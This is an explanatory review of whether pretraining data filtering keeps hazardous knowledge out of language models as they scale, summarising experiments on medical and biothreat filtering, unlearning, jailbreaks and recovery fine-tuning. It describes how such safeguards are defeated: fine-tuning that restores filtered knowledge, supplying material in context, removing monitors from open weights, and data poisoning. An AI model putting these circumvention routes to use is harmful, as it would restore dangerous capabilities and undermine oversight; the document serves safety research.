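# Whether filtering pretraining data keeps working as models learn from fewer examples and generalize better

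## Pretraining filtering and the two ways a better model could defeat it

Pretraining filtering means removing chosen text from a corpus before a developer first trains a language model on it. Developers use it mainly to keep models from learning things that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. It is unclear whether filtering will keep working as models improve, because a model that learns more from less text may acquire the excluded knowledge anyway.

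A language model is a large network of numerical parameters, called weights, that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a corpus of often trillions of tokens. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The model acquires facts because they help with prediction. Some pharmacology in its weights, for example, reduces its errors on a pharmacology paper. A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model answers questions and which requests it declines. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as the stage that gives a model its capabilities, more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as the stage that makes them usable.

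Filtering pretraining data is meant to keep a model from learning harmful knowledge by removing the text that contains it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) grants that this seems a straightforward fix but calls effective filtering an open problem, partly because whether a text is harmful often depends on its context.

### What a filter does

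Pretraining corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computation per document. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter with two stages. The first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material, and the filter removes those that score above a set threshold. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model.

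Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, but usually lowers precision, the share of removed text that really was unwanted. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall at 44% precision. More than half of the text it flagged was therefore harmless, and 2% of the hazardous text still got through. Leaked documents are unwanted documents that the filter misses and the model then trains on. Researchers call the knowledge they want to keep out of the model the forget domain, and the knowledge they want to leave intact the retain domain.

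Some leaks are hard to prevent at any threshold because internet text comes in many languages and a hazardous passage may sit inside an otherwise harmless document. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may discover a filter's failure only at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it may require retraining the model from scratch.

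### Why a developer would prefer ignorance to refusal

Developers can instead let the model learn everything and then train it to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights, and users keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around the training). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an initiative that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Another option is unlearning, which trains the finished model to suppress a capability it already has. Casper and colleagues report that the best unlearning methods examined by outside testers stop working after several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset).

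This weakness matters most for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, switch off any external monitor and fine-tune the model at will, and the developer cannot recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesized that a model never trained on the dangerous material would be much harder to misuse, since an attacker would have to add the knowledge instead of unlocking what was already there. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so filtering can only make misuse harder. Researchers measure how much harder with recovery fine-tuning, in which they train a filtered model on text from the filtered domain and see how much it needs before the missing capability returns.

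Developers of closed models need filtering less because they can monitor what users ask, but they may still want it as one layer among several. Rathi and Radford suggest that such a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. That would reduce the main drawback of filtering, which is that it removes biology knowledge useful to vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

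Bengio and colleagues find that filtering seems more effective at limiting harmful capabilities when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. This is likely because, as O'Brien and colleagues argue, models learn precise scientific facts from a small subset of documents, while toxicity or a willingness to go along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can develop from text that no filter would remove. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering also does poorly on niche scientific topics, which would make sense if the related science left in the corpus reveals much about them. Only a few experiments support the finding that filtering works well on broad domains, so it is best taken as a working generalization.

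### What remains open

Whether the protection from filtering lasts depends on two questions that Casper and colleagues leave unanswered. They say it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models require increasingly extensive filtering. A more sample-efficient model needs fewer examples to learn the same thing. They also ask whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data, which a working filter lets through.

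The two questions correspond to two ways a better model could defeat a filter. It may learn from the documents the filter missed, because a handful is now enough. Or it may work out the missing knowledge from permitted text, without seeing any of those documents. A developer would have to respond to these differently, and an experiment on one may provide no evidence about the other.

### Learning from what the filter missed

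Shilov and colleagues state the first worry, that even small amounts of mislabelled content could give rise to dangerous capabilities because larger models are more sample-efficient. Suppose a corpus holds 10,000 hazardous documents, all stating the same dangerous fact, and the developer trains for one epoch, a single full pass over the data. A filter with 99% recall removes 9,900 of the documents and misses 100, so the model gets 100 exposures to the fact. That is too few for a model that needs 1,000 exposures to learn the fact, but enough for one that needs only 50.

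Keeping the first model ignorant means leaking fewer than 1,000 documents, which takes a recall above 90%. For the second model the limit is 50 documents, and recall has to exceed 99.5%. More generally, if the corpus holds H hazardous documents and the model learns the fact after k exposures, then over one epoch

recall must exceed 1 − k/H.

The share of hazardous documents that the filter can miss, k/H, shrinks in proportion to k, so a model that is 20 times more sample-efficient needs a filter that misses a twentieth as much. The share also shrinks as the corpus grows. With ten times as much text and ten times as many hazardous documents, the second model would need a filter with recall above 99.95%, and a second epoch would halve the share it could miss.

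This is demanding. With the 98% recall and 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues report, a filter applied to the invented corpus would miss 200 hazardous documents, four times as many as the second model needs. It would already be removing about 12,500 harmless documents along with the 9,800 hazardous ones.

The 1,000 and the 50 in this example are made up, though researchers have measured exposure counts in real models, and learning is more gradual than a fixed threshold implies. Other simplifications matter more, and they bias the example in opposite directions. Real hazardous documents cover many facts. If the 10,000 documents were spread evenly over 100 facts, 99% recall would leave about one document per fact, and even the second model would learn none of them. But a filter's misses are unlikely to be random. A classifier that misses one document in an unfamiliar language or format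 will probably miss others like it, so the leaked documents may cluster on the same facts, which an average recall figure would not show.

Shilov and colleagues also draw on research into data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Because the number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models grow, they infer that larger models will need increasingly accurate classifiers. This is suggestive, but attackers design their documents to have an effect, unlike the documents that a filter misses by accident.

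Rathi and Radford argue, however, that a sufficiently large model is sample-efficient enough to learn the retain domain from whatever text survives an aggressive filter. A developer could then lower the filter's threshold and remove nearly all of the forget domain, accepting poor precision because the model would still learn enough of the retain domain. Greater sample efficiency therefore makes wrongly removing a document less harmful, but it also makes each leaked document more dangerous. Experiments would have to show which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between subjects, since some forget domains are much more entangled with neighbouring subjects than others.

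### Working out what the filter removed

The second route works even if the filter makes no mistakes. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes how censoring dangerous knowledge removes explicit statements of it but may leave hints scattered across many training documents, which a model might piece together. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and are not in the prompt. As a harmless example, someone could delete every mention of one compound's boiling point from a corpus but leave in the boiling points of its chemical relatives. A competent chemist could estimate the missing value, and a model that generalizes well might do the same.

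Improving the filter's recall does not block the second route. A filter that caught every document stating the boiling point would still leave the pattern from which a model could infer it, and the developer could remove that pattern only by also removing chemistry that the model is supposed to know. Developers also need to track how much a model can infer from the facts it was allowed to learn, whereas for the first route they need to track how many exposures it needs to learn a fact. A model might improve at one much faster than at the other.

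Leakage and inference are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had some basic French although its developers had trained it on English documents. A few of those documents contained short French phrases, so the French came from leakage within permitted documents, not from inference. Anyone who claims that a model has rederived excluded knowledge has to rule out such leakage. Some cases are also ambiguous, because filters target text *about* the forget domain, and some text may improve a model's performance there without being about it.

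### Supplying the material afterwards

A user can also bypass filtering by putting the missing material into the prompt or letting the model find it with a search tool. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect removal of knowledge after training is not enough, because the model can behave as if it had never lost the knowledge once the material is back in context. The same is true of knowledge that a filter kept out from the start, as O'Brien and colleagues confirmed in experiments on their filtered models. This bypass does not depend on the model's sample efficiency, because the model reads the material in context instead of learning it in training.

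How much an attacker gains this way is less certain. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues expect the same of models, but they knew of no direct test in large ones. A model without the filtered knowledge may also be easier to supervise. Rathi and Radford expect that it would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject in its visible reasoning, which gives a monitor more to detect. This helps the developer of a closed model but not of an open-weight one, because anyone running the weights can remove the monitor.

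### Two meanings of "benefit"

Whether filtering works better or worse as models improve depends on how its benefit is measured. The relative benefit is the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size trained in the same way on the full corpus. The absolute benefit depends only on what the filtered model can do. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a small model might score 40 on a test of hazardous knowledge without filtering and 30 with it, while a larger one scores 80 and 50. The relative benefit has tripled, from 10 points to 30, but the larger filtered model still scores higher than either small model. If models became dangerous at a score of 35, filtering would bring the small model below that threshold but not the large one.

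The same caution applies to Rathi and Radford's measure, the compute slowdown, which is how many times more training compute a filtered model uses than an unfiltered one to reach the same loss on the forget domain. With a slowdown of S, a filtered model trained with compute C is only as good in that domain as an unfiltered model trained with C/S. If S stays at 100 while developers multiply their training compute by 100, the filtered model becomes as good in the forget domain as the unfiltered model was before the increase. Its ability there stays constant only if S rises as fast as C. A rising slowdown is therefore a good sign for filtering as an intervention, but the filtered model can still improve in the forget domain with every increase in scale, as Rathi and Radford's models did.

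The relative benefit is the natural measure for a developer choosing whether to filter at all, and the absolute benefit is the natural measure for one deciding whether a particular model is safe to release. Even the relative benefit might not keep growing. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of "U-shaped" scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective, as very capable models learn from the few samples that slip through or from examples in the prompt. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and they call for scaling studies beyond 7 billion.

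## Token filtering in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

The main evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale comes from experiments Rathi and Radford published in January 2026. They trained several series of models, each series on a differently filtered version of the same corpus, and compared them with a series trained on the unfiltered corpus. The gap in medical knowledge between models trained on filtered and unfiltered data widened as the models grew.

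### Medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Models this small know too little about biological weapons for a test to measure, so Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain, with biology as the nearest part of the retain domain. They defined medicine as what would be useful in a clinic. This included symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical genetics.

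The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. In early trials on ordinary web text, even models with 1.8 billion parameters did badly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical ability to remove. All the models were compute-optimal, meaning the amount of training text was matched to the number of parameters to get the lowest loss for the compute, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model had 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it trained on about 30 times as much text and used roughly 900 times the compute. At a fixed recall, its training data also contained about 30 times as much text that the filter should have removed but missed.

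### Removing documents and removing tokens

A document filter discards every page that its classifier labels as medical. A token filter keeps the page and acts only on the medical tokens in it. Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the model's context but ignores errors in predicting them, so the model is not trained to produce them. Removal ignores those errors too, and replaces each medical token with a placeholder so that the model cannot use it as context. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical terms from their context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

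The argument for filtering tokens rather than whole documents is that medical text is scattered across the corpus. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and still passed the filter. The document filter also discarded a lot of nonmedical text, because only half of the tokens it removed were medical.

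Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling pages, since nobody has a large collection of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford applied a sparse autoencoder to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these very strongly (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spread to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of them, which lets the filter catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

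Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a smaller classifier. The classifier consisted of two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a linear classifier on top. Reading in both directions helps because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security depending on what comes after it.

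The token classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.894 on held-out web text. The document classifier scored higher on its own task (0.941) but was less effective as a filter. When Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of both on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine.

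### Results at 1.8 billion parameters

For the largest models, the compute slowdown on medical text was around 30× with document filtering and over 7,000× with token removal. Document and token filtering both became more effective as compute increased, and token filtering worked better at every model size.

In compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 30× slowdown corresponds to a model about 5.5 times smaller. The document-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters thus predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. For token removal, the 7,000× slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million, so the 7,000× figure appears to depend on extending the baseline's trend beyond the sizes it was fitted on. It is less certain than the 30× figure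 and is best read as "very large".

Loss also exaggerates the effect of token filtering. A model that has never been trained to produce medical words will give them very low probabilities, so its loss on a medical paper will be high however much it understands. Shilov and colleagues had a similar problem in some of their experiments on removing knowledge, so they recalibrated their models' token probabilities before comparing losses. Rathi and Radford addressed the problem by also testing their largest models on exams.

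After some training on the multiple-choice format, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical questions, one from Indian entrance exams and one in the style of the United States licensing exam. The unfiltered baseline scored substantially higher. Filtering had no noticeable effect on scores in other sciences and the humanities, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

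The differences also appeared when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' free-form answers to common health questions. Rathi and Radford put the drop in correctness from token filtering at 10× in their text and at up to 20× in a figure caption. Asked how adults get botulism, one loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model correctly mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria, so it may have learned fragments of medicine from pages the filter let through.

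The exams confirm that filtering removed usable knowledge at one model size. The smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical questions for a meaningful comparison with the filtered ones, so the finding that filtering becomes more effective with scale depends only on loss.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data. They trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed then refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal training mostly requires the model to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy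 if the filter has removed nearly all of the medical ones.

### Why the slowdown grows

The growth of the slowdown follows from the shape of the two loss curves. Loss tends to fall with training compute C along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose that on medical text

unfiltered loss = aC^(−α) and filtered loss = bC^(−β),

where all four constants are positive. Rathi and Radford found that the exponent was smaller for the filtered models, so β is less than α and the filtered line is flatter.

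To find the slowdown, take a filtered model trained with compute C and ask how much compute C′ an unfiltered model needs for the same loss. Setting a(C′)^(−α) equal to bC^(−β) and solving gives C′ = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α). The slowdown S is C divided by C′:

S = (b/a)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

Since β is less than α, the exponent 1 − β/α is positive and S rises with compute. But the filtered loss bC^(−β) falls with compute if β is positive, so filtering's relative benefit can grow while its absolute benefit shrinks.

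Invented numbers show how far the two measures can diverge. Let α = 0.10, β = 0.05, a = 4 and b = 4.4, with compute measured in units of the smallest training run.

| Training compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Slowdown | Compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 2.6× | 0.39 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 3.50 | 26× | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 2.78 | 259× | 39 |

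The slowdown grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last. Over the same range, the filtered model improves as much as an unfiltered model would with 100 times the compute. If some medical task became possible at a loss of 3, the unfiltered model would reach that loss between the first and second rows, and the filtered model between the second and third. Filtering would have delayed the capability by a factor of more than 100 in compute, which is valuable, but only a β of zero would have prevented it.

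Slowdowns reach such large numbers because the ratio of the two losses is raised to the power 1/α, which is 10 in this example. A filtered loss 10% above the baseline's therefore gives a slowdown of 2.6×. With the same α, a slowdown of 7,000× would mean a loss about 2.4 times the baseline's.

β may be smaller than α because the unfiltered model gets more medical text every time its corpus grows, while the filtered model gets only the medical text that leaks through and what can be learned about medicine from related subjects. If so, β depends on the filter's recall and on how closely the forget domain is tied to the rest of the corpus, and there is no reason to expect medicine's value to hold for another subject. The document filter's results give this explanation some support, since it leaked far more medical text than the token filter and had a much smaller slowdown. Even so, its slowdown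 was still growing at 1.8 billion parameters, so the leaks had not begun to cancel the benefit of filtering over this range.

### When the labels are wrong

The 7,000× figure came from an imperfect filter, whose token classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of more errors, Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of the classifier's labels in both directions and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered with the altered labels. Flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this removed much of the filter's effect. Further errors mattered less at higher error rates, because less of the effect remained.

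Shilov and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in a simpler setting. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the forget domain, and let a varying share of the Spanish stories past the filter. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once a few got through. They controlled the labels exactly, so the leaked stories are the only plausible cause. But the model learns Spanish in general from each leaked story, and it probably wouldn't learn as much about one piece of technical knowledge from a leaked document about another.

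These results support the worry about leaked documents, but neither experiment measures how the effect of leaks changes with scale in large models. Measuring that would require holding the error rate fixed across a series of much larger models and checking whether the slowdown keeps growing. The errors in both experiments were also random, whereas a real classifier's misses probably cluster.

Rathi and Radford also tested their idea that a developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking, using thresholds that removed different shares of the corpus. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters came closer to the ideal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. But at any given model size, these filters also raised the loss on non-medical text. A developer that lowers the threshold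 to catch more medical text therefore loses some general ability and needs a larger model to recover it, unless its models can learn the material it wants to keep from much less text.

Filtering also has to start early. Models that trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run, and on filtered text after that, lost about nine tenths of the slowdown. Rathi and Radford think this makes a separate model for trusted users more practical, because a developer could teach a copy of the filtered model the missing subject with fairly little compute. The same finding means that a developer who discovers a gap in the filter halfway through training would get much less benefit from fixing it then.

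### How much text restores the missing knowledge

An attacker with the weights would fine-tune the model rather than ask it these questions. In their recovery fine-tuning, Rathi and Radford trained each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered baseline's. They compared filtering with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a leading unlearning method. RMU trains a finished model so that its internal activity on text from the domain to be forgotten points in a random direction, while its activity on other text changes little.

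Before fine-tuning, the model treated with RMU had a higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, and about three times that of the model with medical tokens removed. Its loss then fell sharply within a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, reaching the baseline took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

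Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. But relative to the compute spent on pretraining, larger models of every kind needed less fine-tuning to recover, and RMU merely deteriorated faster. (Protein models trained without viral sequences show a contrary trend in recovery.)

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated part of this work with four models of 113 million to 1,030 million parameters and reported the absolute amounts of text. It also used FineWeb-Edu and filtered out medicine. Its document filter removed 20% of the corpus and caught 99% of medical documents at 45% precision. The proposed method, also called DETER, adds active suppression to this filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction to raise the model's loss on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. This adds about 2% to training compute. The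 table gives the number of PubMed tokens, in millions, that brought each model back to the unfiltered baseline's loss.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

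Restoring the filtered models took very little text. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, or two or three steps of fine-tuning, and at the largest size it was around 0.0005% of the text the model had trained on. The document-filtered models became no harder to restore as they grew ninefold. Token filtering did better at every size, but its advantage over document filtering was only about twofold at 1,030 million parameters, while the ratios that Rathi and Radford report at 1.8 billion imply an advantage of almost ninefold.

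There are good reasons to doubt that this result makes filtering nearly worthless against anyone who can fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, the largest document-filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the baseline's, so there was little to recover. The baseline had learned its medicine from web pages, and some of what a model learns from a few steps on PubMed is probably how journal articles are written. Glarou and Jaggi also measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions when its PubMed loss reached the baseline's. For the document-filtered model with 521 million parameters, the gap to the baseline on these answers had grown from 1.37 before fine-tuning to 1.54, so the model had made no progress on answering questions. With token filtering, the gap had closed only slightly, from 2.64 to 2.34.

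The amount of text needed for recovery therefore depends heavily on what counts as recovery. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of English Wikipedia before training a model with 254 million parameters. Matching the unfiltered baseline's loss on biology then took 85 million tokens, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Recovery after RMU took 13 million. These figures are hundreds of times higher than those for PubMed. The baseline here had trained on Wikipedia's own biology articles, so to match it the filtered model had to learn much of their content as well as their style.

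Filtering beat unlearning in both sets of experiments that compared them directly, one by Rathi and Radford and the other by Shilov and colleagues. It is much less clear how much protection filtering gives in absolute terms. Recovery took more text with DETER than with filtering alone, from 3 times as much at the smallest model size to 20 times at the largest. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for longer, DETER did no better than token filtering on medical questions. They trained each model only once, and they note that even 2.09 million tokens is a small amount of text for an attacker to use.

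### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford conjecture that scaling is U-shaped, with the slowdown eventually shrinking. The slowdown grows only while the filtered loss curve is flatter than the unfiltered one. If the filtered curve steepened until its local slope β exceeded the unfiltered curve's slope α, the exponent 1 − β/α would become negative and the slowdown would shrink as compute increased.

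Leaked documents could produce such a bend even if smaller models showed no sign of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that learning a fact takes 1,000 exposures and that a filter lets through two documents about each medical fact in the corpus of a 61-million-parameter model. The corpus of a 1.8-billion-parameter model is 30 times as large and contains 60 leaked documents per fact, which is still far too few. At 54 billion parameters, the corpus is another 30 times as large and contains 1,800 per fact, so the model learns every fact. If larger models also need fewer exposures, the bend occurs at a smaller model size. The change would be more gradual in practice, but a straight line fitted to models below 2 billion parameters could still miss it.

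There is no evidence yet of such a bend, but the experiments have not covered the model sizes at which it would be expected. The largest model tested, at 1.8 billion parameters, is much smaller than the ones developers worry about. Rathi and Radford would keep filtering even if the bend appeared, partly because a model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason visibly to make up for it.

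Medicine is an imperfect proxy for hazardous knowledge. The experiments measure average performance over thousands of medical facts, but someone trying to build a weapon may need only a few specific facts, and the average could be low even if the filter missed exactly those. However, hazardous knowledge takes up much less of the corpus than medicine, which makes up a large part of the educational web. A developer could therefore remove it along with a wide margin of related text and lose less of everything else.

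The classifiers may also be harder to build for stronger models. They were trained on labels from Gemma 2 9B and Claude, which were far more capable than any model Rathi and Radford trained. Rathi and Radford expect it to be harder to find a labelling model with such an advantage as models grow, and a developer training the most capable model would have no stronger one to label the data. In their tests, token classifiers, unlike document classifiers, could improve on the weak labels they were trained on. Token filters built from coarse labels, where every token takes the label of its sentence or document, worked almost as well as the original filter but fell further behind as the models grew.

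## Deep Ignorance: removing biothreat text from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In August 2025, a few months before Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published "Deep Ignorance". They tested filtering on a subject closer to biological weapons, in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on one test of biothreat knowledge and well below the unfiltered baseline on another, although some of the unwanted text had almost certainly got past the filter.

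### The models and the filters

Each model trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction-following examples. The total was about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual ratio in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and the compute was nearly 60 times that of their largest model. Every model had the same architecture and training settings. When a filter shortened the corpus, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total at 550 billion.

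To build the blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects relevant to biological threats. They kept a term only if such papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. They trained the classifier on the same kind of papers and on versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so it would recognize the material in other formats.

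Deep Ignorance then compared two filters. The "strong" filter removed every document with two or more blocklist terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage the classifier could put harmless documents back, so the filter removed only 4.96%.

### What the filtered models knew

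The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. A model can score well above chance without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options.

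O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated the 405 "shortcut" questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the remaining 868 "robust" ones. They also ran a cloze test on 1,076 of the questions, presenting each answer separately as a continuation of the question. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer, adjusted it for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. The table gives accuracy in percent, with four tests of general ability in the lower half.

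| Test | Chance | Unfiltered baseline | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 25 | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| WMDP-Bio, shortcut questions | 25 | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 25 | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 25 | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
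| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | near 0 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |

Filtering removed nearly all of the baseline's advantage over chance on the cloze test, but only about half on the robust questions. On the robust questions, the baseline scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance.

Those remaining points could come from leaked documents, inference from permitted biology, or skill at eliminating wrong answers. Elimination probably explains most of them. The robust set still includes questions that one or two of the three larger models guessed correctly, and the strong filter did no better on it than the weak one, despite removing nearly twice as many documents in the final stage. O'Brien and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the filtered models on deliberately false biothreat papers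 often raised their scores, though false papers should not teach correct answers. Still, some of the points may reflect real knowledge, and ruling out an implausible answer can require some biology.

Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. After extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, the unfiltered baseline and the weakly filtered model each gained about 2 points on the robust questions, leaving them about 10 points apart.

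Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA probably didn't come from filtering, since the extra multiple-choice training moved the same score by 8 to 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing around a tenth of the documents did so little harm, and came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

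### What got past the filter

The 98% recall and 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cite are the blocklist's scores on a labelled test set. Recall may have been lower on the real corpus, because most of the biothreat documents in the test set were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The web pages in the set came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not show which web pages it missed. Precision was almost certainly lower too, because more than a third of the test documents were about biothreats and far fewer web pages are.

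The filtered models therefore almost certainly trained on some biothreat text, but judging by the cloze test, they learned next to nothing from it. An imperfect filter can work for a model of this size. However, the baseline trained on all the biothreat text in the corpus and still scored only 11 points above chance on the same test. A model that learns so little from all of the text would probably learn almost nothing from a few percent of it, so the experiment was a weak test of whether text that gets past the filter matters.

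A harder test would use a filter that deliberately lets more text through. O'Brien and colleagues released a model that could be used for this test, but did not include it in their comparison of filters. Its filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main stage.

### Whether the result would hold at a hundred times the size

All the models were the same size, so the experiment gives no trend to extrapolate to larger ones. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of scale to future work with larger and more capable models, but their figures allow a rough calculation.

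A model 100 times as large, trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, would need a corpus of about 55 trillion tokens. If biothreat text made up the same share of that corpus and the filter again caught 98% of it, the remaining 2% would be twice as much biothreat text as the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter baseline was trained on. The larger filtered model would then probably have at least as much biothreat knowledge as that baseline, even if it learned no more from each document, and it would have more if it were more sample-efficient.

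This could be too pessimistic. At 20 tokens per parameter, the corpus would be only 25 times as large, and the leaked text would be half of what the baseline saw. The number of papers on biothreats is also limited, so a much larger corpus would contain more copies of them but not proportionally more new ones. However, the filter's recall on web pages may be below 98%. In either case, filtering could lose its absolute benefit but would still have a large relative one, because an unfiltered model of the same size would train on 50 times as much biothreat text.

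The amount of training matters as well as the number of parameters. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline passed 50% on WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight Meta model of about the same size, scored 65% on the robust questions and 46% on the cloze test. The researchers attributed the difference to much more training data and better-tuned settings. Their baseline had therefore learned far less about the subject than a model of its size can, and a filter that was good enough for these models might not be sufficient for one trained as long as Llama.

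### Supplying the missing material

Recovery fine-tuning also suggests that these models learned slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, or two passes over some 24,000 papers from the collection behind the test questions. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered baseline's. Since this much concentrated text did not close the gap, it is unsurprising that scattered leaked documents had little effect. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments used far less text, but it restored loss on medical papers, not the ability to answer questions.

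The effects of filtering also lasted much longer than those of circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores.

This protection is still limited. A fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two GPUs, around 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. So they claim only "resistance" to tampering, which they hope is enough against attackers with little data.

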